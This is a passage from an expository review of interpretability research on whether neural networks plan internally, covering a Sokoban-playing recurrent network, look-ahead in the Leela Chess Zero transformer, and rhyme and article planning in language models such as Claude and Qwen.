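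## A Sokoban player that learned to plan without being given a model

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The player can push only one box at a time and can't pull, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable by trapping a box in a corner or blocking a corridor. Joseph Culberson showed in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem.

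In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to play Sokoban using only rewards. Each level had four boxes and four targets in an area of 8 by 8 squares. The network received 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushed onto a target. It lost 1 point for each box it pushed off a target and 0.01 for every move. Nobody gave the network the rules, and it had no component for predicting the next board or searching through moves.

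The network has three recurrent layers, each with 32 grids of activations called channels. Each grid has one position for every square of the board. To update a position, a layer combines the activations there and on neighbouring squares, using small grids of weights called kernels, which are the same across the board. The three layers run in sequence three times per move, making nine stages of computation, and researchers call each round a tick. The activations carry over to the next move.

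After a billion steps of training, the network solved 99% of levels it had not seen before. Three programs with some built-in structure for planning solved 84%, 57% and 56%. But two ordinary image-processing networks solved 92% and 96%, so a high score alone does not show that a network plans. Two other results suggested planning more strongly. The network's performance fell by only 3.5% with seven boxes instead of four, and it solved about 5% more of a set of harder levels when Guez and colleagues made it stand still for several steps before its first move. They concluded that the network behaved in many ways like a planner, but they had deliberately defined planning by behaviour and did not examine the network's internal workings.

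### A route drawn across the board

Bush and colleagues looked inside a network of the same design, which they had trained themselves and which solved 97.3% of unseen levels. They guessed that it would store its plan square by square, so they trained probes to answer two questions about every square:

- Will the player step onto this square later in the level, and if so, from which direction?
- Will the player push a box off this square later, and if so, in which direction?

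Each probe chose between "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never". The right answers depend on what the network goes on to do, so they are not visible on the board. The table gives the scores for the third layer. A score of 1 is perfect. The five answers count equally, so a probe can't score well by always answering "never".

| Question | Squares the probe sees | Probe on the network | Probe on the raw board |
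|---|---|---|---|
| Player's steps | 1 | 0.85 | 0.23 |
| Player's steps | 9 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box pushes | 1 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Box pushes | 9 | 0.94 | 0.52 |

The contents of a single square reveal almost nothing about a route, so the raw board is a weak baseline in the first and third rows. The comparison is fairer with nine squares, and the network's activations still give much better results than the raw board.

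Bush and colleagues also tested whether the network stores its plan as a list of its next actions in order. Probes for such a list took a whole layer as input and had 64 times as many weights as the one-square probes, but they did only a little better than probes on the raw board. The plan is therefore stored more like a route drawn on a map than a list of directions.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained another network of this design and found that a probe could predict more than 90% of its box movements 50 steps in advance (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024).

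### What the network does with extra time

The plan improves as the network computes. Bush and colleagues made their network stand still for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' predictions of both the player's steps and the box pushes became more accurate over those ticks.

Specially built levels show more clearly what the extra time is for. In each one, a box stands next to a target at the entrance of a corridor. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor, which has another box and target at its far end. With the shortest corridors, the network solved at least half of the levels without extra time. With the next three lengths, it needed one, two and three extra steps to solve at least half. The network needed more time when the second box and target were further away, as one would expect from a program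 that looks ahead.

At first, the plan that the probes decoded during those steps included the tempting push. Meanwhile, a route for the player grew backwards from the far end of the corridor. When the route reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the first box out of the way.

Training also taught the network to use extra steps for planning. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level without touching a box, although every step reduced its reward. Its plan was worse than usual when it began a circle and improved faster than usual while it walked. When the researchers made it stand still for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared.

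### Making the network take the long way round

Bush and colleagues then edited the plan to see whether the network's behaviour would change to match. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the player to reach the boxes, and 200 with a short and a long route for pushing one box to a target. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for the appropriate move to the first square of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random directions of similar size.

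| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random directions succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely. For the player's route in layer 3, the standard deviation between the five random probes was 38 percentage points, so at least one must have worked in many of the levels. Perhaps almost any disturbance along the short route can sometimes make the network leave it. The results for box routes in layer 3 are more convincing because random edits almost never worked there.

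Edits could also improve the network's play. In another 200 levels, each with a corridor that the player could block, the network failed every level unless it had extra time. Adding a single direction to one square, such as the direction for stepping into the corridor, let it solve many of these levels without extra time. An edit that only damaged the network would be unlikely to produce such an improvement.

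All of these levels were simple and made by hand. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tried single edits on difficult standard levels. Editing the direction of a box's next push changed the push as intended in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 83% when they tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not get the box stuck. When they stopped editing, the network usually worked out a better plan and followed it instead.

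The plan and the benefit from extra time also appeared together in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of their network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. Copies whose plans the probes could read more accurately also tended to gain more from standing still. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the network using extra time to improve the plan.

### How the weights build a route

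Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced how the 2024 network builds its plan. They no longer needed probes, because individual channels hold the routes. If a "push right" channel is active at a square, the network will push a box right once the box reaches that square. Of the 96 channels, 20 hold routes for boxes, 10 hold routes for the player, and 29 combine several directions. The researchers call these 59 the path channels. Eight others hold the next action, eight mark targets and other objects, and 21 have no clear meaning.

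In a simplified example of how a route grows, a box stands in square 1 of a row and its target is in square 7. An arrow means the "push right" channel is active.

| | 1 (box) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | | → | |
| After one extension | → | → | | | → | → | |
| After two extensions | → | → | → | → | → | → | |

The first kernels respond to the picture of the board by activating the channel at the box and just before the target. Other kernels then extend the route from both ends. One copies activation from each square to its right-hand neighbour, where a box would be after a push to the right. Another copies it to the left, towards squares a box could come from. The two halves meet after two extensions, whereas a route extended only from the box would need five.

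Real levels have corners and dead ends. Further kernels let a route turn by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's, but they are weaker than the kernels for going straight. Walls put negative values into the channels, which stop a route from running through them. In one 20 by 20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues could follow the network as it abandoned a bad route:

1. One route grew from the box and another grew backwards from the target.
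2. The route from the target reached a junction, where it could continue straight up or turn left. Going straight produced the stronger activation and suppressed the turn.
3. The route went up to a wall, turned, and ran into a second wall.
4. The kernels copied the negative value at the second wall back along the route, just as they copy positive ones, and so weakened it as far as the junction.
5. The left turn was no longer suppressed. The route grew in that direction and met the one coming from the box.

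The suppression in the second step comes from kernels that link the channels for different directions. Each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others at the same square, so a direction with a small advantage soon suppresses the rest. In a level with two equally good routes, right-then-down and down-then-right, both were active at first, but only one was still active by the network's second step. When the researchers removed the links between the two directions, both routes stayed active. This competition developed within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps.

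Two boxes may also have to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. The network keeps the later push in a long-term channel, where it doesn't compete with the earlier push, and moves it to a short-term channel once that earlier push is over.

### Testing the explanation

If the path channels store the plan, erasing their memory should hurt the network's performance more than erasing other channels' memory. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues deleted what a channel had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute the channel's activation from the current board. The channel lost its memory but kept fairly normal values.

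| Channels that lost their memory | Drop in levels solved |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels chosen at random | 41.3% |
| The 37 other channels | 10.5% |

The second row rules out the explanation that the path channels matter more only because there are more of them.

The researchers also edited individual channels to try to make the network take a different action. Editing the channels for the next action worked at least 98.9% of the time, but those channels are so close to the output that this is little evidence of planning. Editing the channels for the box routes worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for the 2024 probe. Editing those for the player's routes worked 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for the probe. The player's routes affect the next action only when the player isn't pushing a box, but the test also included cases where it was. Taufeeque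 and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also used channels that merely correlate with the plan.

To test the account of dead ends, the researchers looked for moments when part of a route faded next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This stopped the route from fading 85.1% of the time in the long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in the short-term channels, perhaps because negative values there have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions. In the 20 by 20 level, the same change made the network try to connect its route through a wall.

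The researchers also used this explanation to repair a failure. The network could solve that level at its original size but not when they enlarged it to 40 by 40, because the activation faded before the route was complete. They had already replaced the network's final stage, which works only on boards of the original size, with a small probe. Strengthening the kernels that update the layers from one tick to the next should let routes grow longer, and the network solved the larger level after they multiplied those weights by 1.2. The paper's main text gives the factor as 1.4, but its appendix shows the plan stuck in a loop at that setting.

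### A model that nobody put there

The kernels encode part of the transition function, namely where a box ends up after each push, and other weights mark walls as impassable. Training by reward alone produced both, so the network is "model-free" only in its training. But nobody has shown that the network's model is complete. Sokoban's rules also determine, for example, when another box is in the way and whether the player can get behind a box to push it. So Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only some components of a transition model.

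The network also uses this information to forecast. As it plays, it represents where possible pushes would take a box, and changing that representation changes what it does. The theorems about capable agents could not have shown that the network forecasts in this way.

Whether the network plans depends on how it judges its routes, and the evidence on this is weaker. Bush and colleagues relied mainly on pictures of decoded plans from levels they had built for the purpose. In some, the planned routes took two boxes to the same target until one route changed. In others, the researchers added a wall across a route and the network found a way round it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the network sometimes kept to the longer route. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a number representing the value of each plan and did not find one. They concluded, with low confidence, that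 the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest value.

The competition between channels partly fills this gap by choosing between routes, but it works more like a race than a comparison of rewards. Routes grow at about the same speed, so the shorter one usually connects first and suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by starting the network with two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one had two, it chose the shorter.

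This is still planning by the definition used here, because the network forms possible sequences of pushes, drops those that would run into a wall, selects one that connects a box to a target, and acts on it. But its planning is narrow. The kernels that start a route respond to boxes and targets, and nothing in Taufeeque and colleagues' account suggests that the network could search for anything else. By contrast, the general-purpose search that Wentworth expects training to favour could take on new goals.

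Taufeeque and colleagues describe the network as a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for a trained program that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. The worry is that this goal may differ from the one it was trained on. The two differ slightly here because training penalised the network for every step, while the network favours whichever route connects first. This makes little difference in ordinary levels. To make the network choose a much longer route, the researchers had to draw most of the route themselves.

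### Other networks and other games

Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels, extension kernels and competition between directions in four more networks they trained from different random starting weights, so the mechanism is not an accident of one training run. They still can't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the network's choice of route when there is no good reason for it to change.

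Sokoban suits this design unusually well. The board is small and fully visible, each move has only one possible result, and a push affects only neighbouring squares. A kernel that copies activation one square to the right is already close to a rule for pushing a box right. Guez and colleagues found that a recurrent network without the grid layout solved only 74% of levels, and that extra time did not help it.

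Bush and colleagues found similar signs of planning in networks with other layouts, including one with a single layer and nine ticks per move, and one with nine layers and a single tick. The nine-layer network solved 94.2% of unseen levels and gained 5.3% on harder ones from extra time, while the single-layer network solved 84.9% and gained only 0.8%. They also studied a network with 24 processing blocks and no recurrence, which has to start from scratch on each move. It still had a grid of activations matching the board. Probes for box routes became more accurate up to about the tenth block, and those for the player's route up to about the sixteenth. This suggests that the network first works out where the boxes should go and then how the player should move.

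For games other than Sokoban, Bush and colleagues have only preliminary results from Mini PacMan, another grid game, in which players collect food in a maze while ghosts chase them. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether model-free agents plan implicitly in open-ended environments. Bush and colleagues consider it an open question whether a generic network can learn to plan in a generic environment.

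## Look-ahead in a chess network that does no search

Looking ahead is harder in chess than in Sokoban because a piece can affect squares on the far side of the board and an opponent makes every second move. The most detailed evidence that a network can look ahead in chess comes from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine based on a neural network. Its developers built it to win games rather than to study planning.

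Leela normally combines a network with a search program, but Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone. The network takes in a position and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. It is a transformer with 109 million weights in 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, as a language model treats a word or part of a word, so every square has its own activations in each layer. A move's score depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, called the target square. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached a rating above 2600 in fast games on Lichess.

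The network learned to imitate a search. An earlier version of Leela produced the training data by exploring a tree of possible continuations, at each point following the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions found so far after that move, P is the network's own probability for the move, N is its number of visits, and c sets how much the search explores. Moves that turn out well get more visits. If 600 of 800 visits go to one move, the network's target probability for that move is 75%.

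As with DeepMind's chess transformer, a search program did the forecasting in advance, and the network could have learned to match its results either by recognising patterns or by looking ahead itself. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) add in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that the visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search.

### Puzzles that should require look-ahead

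Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They count each player's turn as a move, so the third move is the player's second. They kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

- a much smaller Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave none of the player's moves in the line more than 10%;
- the large network gave each of those moves at least 50%;
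- the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, remained. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate from h4. Giving up the knight makes sense only because of the rook move, so a network that looks ahead should represent something about h4 before it moves the knight.

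For activation patching, the researchers altered each position by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece, choosing changes that affected the large network but hardly affected the small one. In the knight puzzle, the change was at h6, on the same file as h4.

### Signs of a move two turns away

The researchers then patched one square in one layer at a time. In the knight puzzle, h6 mattered most in the early layers, as expected, because the two inputs differed there. In the middle layers h4 mattered most, and in the last layers it was g6, where the network computes the score of the knight move.

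The same sequence appeared across the whole set of puzzles. In layer 10, patching the target square of the third move lowered the log-odds of the right first move by 1.88 on average, which would reduce a move's probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers patched the most influential square in each puzzle other than the two target squares and the altered square. This lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce the probability from 50% to 37%.

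The second result concerns how information gets from h4 to g6. Squares exchange information through attention heads, 24 in each layer. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, which set how much information each square takes from each other square. One head in layer 12 stood out, and its largest entry often linked the third move's target to the first move's. Setting that single entry to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

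Other heads seem to compute what the later move would achieve. The researchers found 78 heads whose attention follows the legal moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. When the third move would bring a rook to a square, they blocked the rook heads from moving information out of that square. Such interventions lowered the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. I find this experiment the most informative, because what a rook would attack from a square it hasn't reached yet is a consequence of a possible action.

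In the third result, a probe given the target of the first move identified the target of the third with 92% accuracy after layer 12, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. A probe on the small network would have been a fairer comparison, because training makes many facts about the present position easier to read, and some of those may make the next moves easy to guess.

The results are good evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, but the filters favoured sacrifices and positions where look-ahead was likely. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replied by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were generally much weaker in the remaining 17%. The experiments therefore don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game.

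Puzzle results can also be a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a larger Leela network further on puzzles alone, its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its rating fell by about 260 points.

### Longer lines and rival lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to longer puzzles. The seventh move, the player's fourth, seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead. Patching that move's target square had a small effect, and a probe could read the square from this network only slightly better than from a random one.

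The effect of the fifth move depended on the pattern of squares. It was strong if the opponent had just captured the piece that made the third move, but barely visible if the fifth move captured the piece the opponent had just moved. The head in layer 12 responded to similar patterns whether they came in moves one to three or in moves three to five. It was more important in lines that ended in checkmate, and another head in the same layer was more important in other lines.

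Cruz also searched about four million puzzles and found some 600 in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%, with a clear continuation after both. Patching the third move's target square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. The network therefore represents more than one line at once. But the probabilities of all the moves add up to 100%, so weakening one of two leading moves automatically strengthens the other. The experiment therefore does not show that the network compares the lines before its final step.

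Later work on a larger Leela network suggests that it assesses moves largely separately and in parallel, and that its output stage then picks the move with the highest score. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) splits the network's computation into features and identifies the 100 that most affected each of its two likeliest moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features, and 1.6% when the network was confident. Switching off a feature for one move also affected later features for that move far more than those for its rival. Leela's usual search, by contrast, uses what it finds in one line to decide which line to examine next.

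### Right answers that the last layers override

A network can also look ahead successfully and then play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found which move Leela would choose if it stopped after a given layer by switching off everything the later layers add and passing the activations to the normal output stage. These shortened networks could play chess, though not well. They were rated 993 after layer 5, 1117 after layer 11 and 1670 after layer 13, compared with 2268 for the full network.

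The table shows one puzzle layer by layer. The tactic is much like the one in the earlier example. Black's knight gives check on g3, a pawn takes it, and a rook gives checkmate from h6.

| Read after | Knight to g3 (right) | Queen to g1 | Rook to h6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 27% | 23% | 3% |
| Layer 9 | 19% | 49% | 9% |
| Layer 11 | 39% | 22% | 28% |
| Layer 12 | 28% | 3% | 52% |
| Layer 13 | 49% | 2% | 10% |
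| Full network | 88% | 0% | 0% |

The queen move is a check that simply loses the queen. Sandmann and colleagues interpret the rook move in layer 12 as a quiet regrouping, but the same move gives checkmate two turns later. The output stage may therefore have read a stored future move as the current one.

The network's final output ranks the right move first in this puzzle, but in many others the right move ranks first only in some middle layer. Sandmann and colleagues call these "forgotten puzzles". Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, they found 23,601 puzzles that Leela solved and 8,648 forgotten ones. In every forgotten puzzle, the network could find the rest of the line once it was given the first moves. Nearly half of these lines end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

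One explanation would be that look-ahead fails in these positions and the middle layers are right by luck. The researchers tested this by repeating the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles:

- Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect in the middle layers.
- Zeroing the single attention entry lowered the log-odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases.
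- A probe read the third move's target with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

So the look-ahead still runs and raises the probability of the right move, but something later in the network outweighs it. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the right move was still ahead just before the last step of the last layer.

The moves in forgotten puzzles suggest that the later layers favour safer play. The right line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. To measure this preference, Sandmann and colleagues used formulas from an old version of Stockfish that score features such as king safety. They calculated how each legal move would change these scores, then averaged the changes, weighted by each layer's move probabilities. The early and middle layers favoured moves that threaten the opponent, and the later ones increasingly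 favoured moves that protect the player.

They then steered the activations in layer 13 so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network. This recovered about 6,200 of the forgotten puzzles (71.7%). On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had solved before.

Steering in random directions helped much less, so a preference for safety probably causes many of the failures. But steering towards aggression also solved about a third of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had got right. Puzzle answers are often sacrifices and checks, so this steering can produce some of them even when the network had not already computed the solution. The 71.7% may therefore overstate how often the safety preference was the only obstacle.

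When the researchers ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the right move, so the training target doesn't explain the forgetting. Avoiding risk is presumably a good rule in most of the positions Leela trained on, and the network also applies it in rare positions where the rule is wrong. Four other Leela networks also forgot solutions, but the researchers didn't test why.

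Finding an algorithm inside a network therefore does not show that the algorithm determines the output. In these puzzles, Leela's look-ahead finds the winning sacrifice, but Leela plays a different move. Discovering this requires examining both the look-ahead and the moves.

### Tactical patterns or search

Cruz concedes that these methods can't settle whether Leela plans or matches sophisticated patterns. It might have learned, for example, that giving up a knight near the king tends to work when a rook can reach the right file. Such a pattern would involve both g6 and h4, so patching h4 would impair the network's choice of move, and a probe could read the rook's move. The small network's failure on these puzzles doesn't rule this out, because the large one has almost 300 times as many weights to store patterns in. Using a future move from a remembered pattern is still look-ahead in the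 sense used here, but the network would have learned that the combination works during training rather than working it out during play.

The heads that trace what a piece would attack from its future square are evidence against the view that the network only matches patterns, as is the head that works at several stages of a line. Some of the larger network's mistakes are evidence for that view. In a position from Lin and colleagues, White can checkmate immediately with the queen, but the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When the researchers removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the queen move rose to 91.7%. A program that searched even one move ahead would play the checkmate with or without that pawn.

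Miłosz and colleagues found that the same network solved 99.9% of mates in one, 92.6% of mates in three and 58.0% of mates in five. Accuracy would decline this way if the network looked ahead less reliably over longer sequences, but also if it relied on learned patterns that covered fewer of the longer combinations.

Unfamiliar positions could help to separate look-ahead from remembered patterns. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tests language models on randomly placed pieces, with fewer pawns than usual because pawn structures carry most of the familiar patterns. If the squares of future moves still affected Leela's output in such positions, remembered patterns would be a much less likely explanation.

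Evidence of search over alternatives would have to include the opponent's options. Patching the squares of the opponent's replies had little effect on its own in either study, although Cruz's probes could decode those replies. Convincing evidence would show the network representing a line, finding a reply that refutes it, and switching to another, much as the Sokoban network dropped a route that ran into a wall. Jenner and colleagues' puzzles are poorly suited to showing this because the filters kept only positions with one winning line and an obvious reply.

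## Planning ahead inside language models

A chess network trains on games, where the value of a move depends on what comes later, but a language model's basic training involves only predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Given a text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Yet such models can write couplets whose second line makes sense and rhymes with the first.

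A model could improvise the second line of a rhyming couplet. It would write whatever suited the first line and look for a rhyme only at the last word, when there might be no rhyming word that made sense. Or it could choose the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it.

Hanna and Ameisen divide this second strategy into two parts. In forward planning, the model internally represents a later word, and that representation causes the model to write it. In backward planning, the representation also affects the words leading up to the later word. Suppose a model represents "Austin" as soon as it has read "The capital of Texas", and removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" two words later. This is only forward planning, because the model would have written "is" next regardless of which city was the capital. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only when both parts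 are present. Backward planning is a form of look-ahead because the model uses its representation of a future word to choose the present one.

### A rhyme chosen before the line begins

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

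The researchers split the model's activations into sparse features and traced which ones led to the last word. The sound of "grab it" had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to improvise.

They then edited these features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They also suppressed both words at the line break and added a feature for "green" there, taken from another poem, which made the model likely to end the line with "green". The same edit at any other token had no effect.

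The "rabbit" feature also influenced the middle of the line by activating features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Haiku wrote a phrase that suited "habit" instead. In a random sample of 25 poems, they added either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Haiku ended its line with the added word 70% of the time. For example, after a first line about boxes of books, it described shelves of stories as "vibrant and green". By Hanna and Ameisen's definition, Haiku plans both forward and backward here.

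Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their method missed some features or the model does not always plan. They also say that their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present successes. Their work shows that a language model can plan a rhyme, but not how often it does.

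In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic used a different method to repeat part of the experiment on a newer and more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. They trained one copy of the model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. At the line break after "grab it", the description mentioned a rabbit several times. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. When the steering was strong enough, this worked about half the time, and the model wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

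This is good evidence of forward planning but weaker evidence of backward planning, because most of that line is the same as before. The steering result matters more than the description because the descriptions can be wrong. The one for this couplet included a phrase about a white jacket that was nowhere in the prompt, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) recommends looking for recurring themes rather than trusting single claims.

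### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Outside researchers can't examine Claude's activations, so they have turned to models with public weights. Hanna and Ameisen studied five of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They began with a much simpler task than poetry. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an", and the right choice depends on the word that follows, "accountant".

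All five models usually wrote "a" where it was correct. The two smallest wrote "a" every time, and only the largest correctly chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The researchers then looked for features that represented the upcoming noun and were already active before the article. Setting these features to zero made models do worse where they had correctly chosen "an". Making the features five times as strong greatly improved performance in cases where a model had failed. Neither edit made much difference when the right answer was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

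When the researchers strengthened the "accountant" feature but held all the other features fixed, so that it could act only directly, its effect on the choice of article was much weaker than when the others could change. Much of its influence must therefore pass through other features, including some that promote one article or the other. This counts against the possibility that the feature just happens to push directly towards "an", without any step that works out which article the noun needs.

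The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word, in which case writing "an" would just be starting that word. A second task makes this less likely. The prompt "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is 1", which is hardly a single word. Smaller models could compute that one dog remained but did not use that number to choose the verb, and wrote "there are 1 dog".

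Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning appears late because it is hard to learn. A model needs to represent a coming word and also learn how to prepare for it, which differs from task to task. Training on recorded text also does little to reward preparation, because the text supplies the correct "an" even if the model would have written "a". A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own output has to continue from its own mistakes, so this training may reward planning more. The results from these small models may therefore be weak evidence about stronger models that have had a lot of such training.

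### Two tests of whether a line leads to its rhyme

Rhyming couplets require the same kind of preparation over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen gave their models the first lines of 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of planning for most of the second line. Near its end, features that detect that a line is about to finish made the model copy information about the rhyme from the end of the first line.

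To test this, they intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. The larger models then ended about 40% of their second lines with the new rhyme. The words before the rhyme also changed, but not in a way that clearly prepared for it. When they removed the last word of each new line and had the model complete it again while steering it towards the new rhyme, it produced that rhyme no more often than when they gave it the line it had originally written. They concluded that the models plan forward in couplets but show no strong backward planning. The exceptions were short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote the phrase.

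In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion about 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, counting a model before and after instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions) as two. For each of ten rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines, then steered the model with the difference between two rhymes' averages. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, and often changed the middle of the second line as well. After a first line ending in "wing", Google's Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing" without steering. Steered towards rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

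To test for backward planning, they removed the whole first line and the last word of the second. The model had to complete "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with no sign that it came from a couplet. All 23 models produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the second line must contain words that make its rhyme likely.

The two tests probably gave different results because of the first line. Hanna and Ameisen left it and the steering in place, so the model could find the rhyme without help from the words in between. Maar and colleagues removed both, which makes a weak effect easier to detect. Their result doesn't show that the preparation was extensive, or that the model represented a particular word in advance. If lines that rhyme with "night" often contain "golden", a model could learn to write "golden" after a line ending in "night" without representing "light".

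The same caution applies to questions and answers. Maar and colleagues steered 23 models at the question mark, for instance from "an eye" towards "a heart", and all of them then used "an" less and "a" more. Changing how often a model writes "an" is a much lower standard than the model writing "an" where it is correct. Hanna and Ameisen's smallest models did not meet the higher standard, because they always wrote "a".

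### A stricter definition, in verse and in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) sets a higher standard. A feature counts as part of a plan only if it promotes a specific later token and suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token between that and the later one, and removes the later one from the text. If the feature affects the later token only just before the model writes it, the model counts as improvising. The paper excludes cases where the later token is already in the prompt or where the edit produces nonsense.

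Given the carrot line, Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". No feature met the standard. One group of features responded to the sound at the end of "grab it" and another to the compulsion in "had to", and together they produced "habit" at the last moment. The model thus improvised a rhyme that suited the first line in sound and sense.

The same model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task, it had to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. When it was about to write a comma in the sorting command, a feature already promoted the "1" that picks out the second item eight tokens later (Python counts from 0). The comma was useful only if more code followed it. When the feature was suppressed, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

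Nainani and colleagues classified 13 of the 60 programming tasks that the model solved as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified. A version of the model without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In one of the tasks it failed, the untuned model represented both the correct token and a wrong one, and it produced the right formula when the researchers suppressed the wrong one. Instruction tuning seems to have improved the model's choice of plan rather than created its ability to plan.

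Even this standard leaves some doubt about what a feature represents. The instructions for the sorting task already mention the second value, so the feature may promote "1" because it represents that part of the instructions, rather than a token the model plans to write.

### A rhyme that a probe can read but the model does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) most clearly illustrates the difference between information that can be decoded from a model's activations and information the model uses. Ma and Rui had 14 models from the Qwen3, Google Gemma-3 and Meta Llama-3 families each complete 1,200 couplets. They then trained linear probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at a single token.

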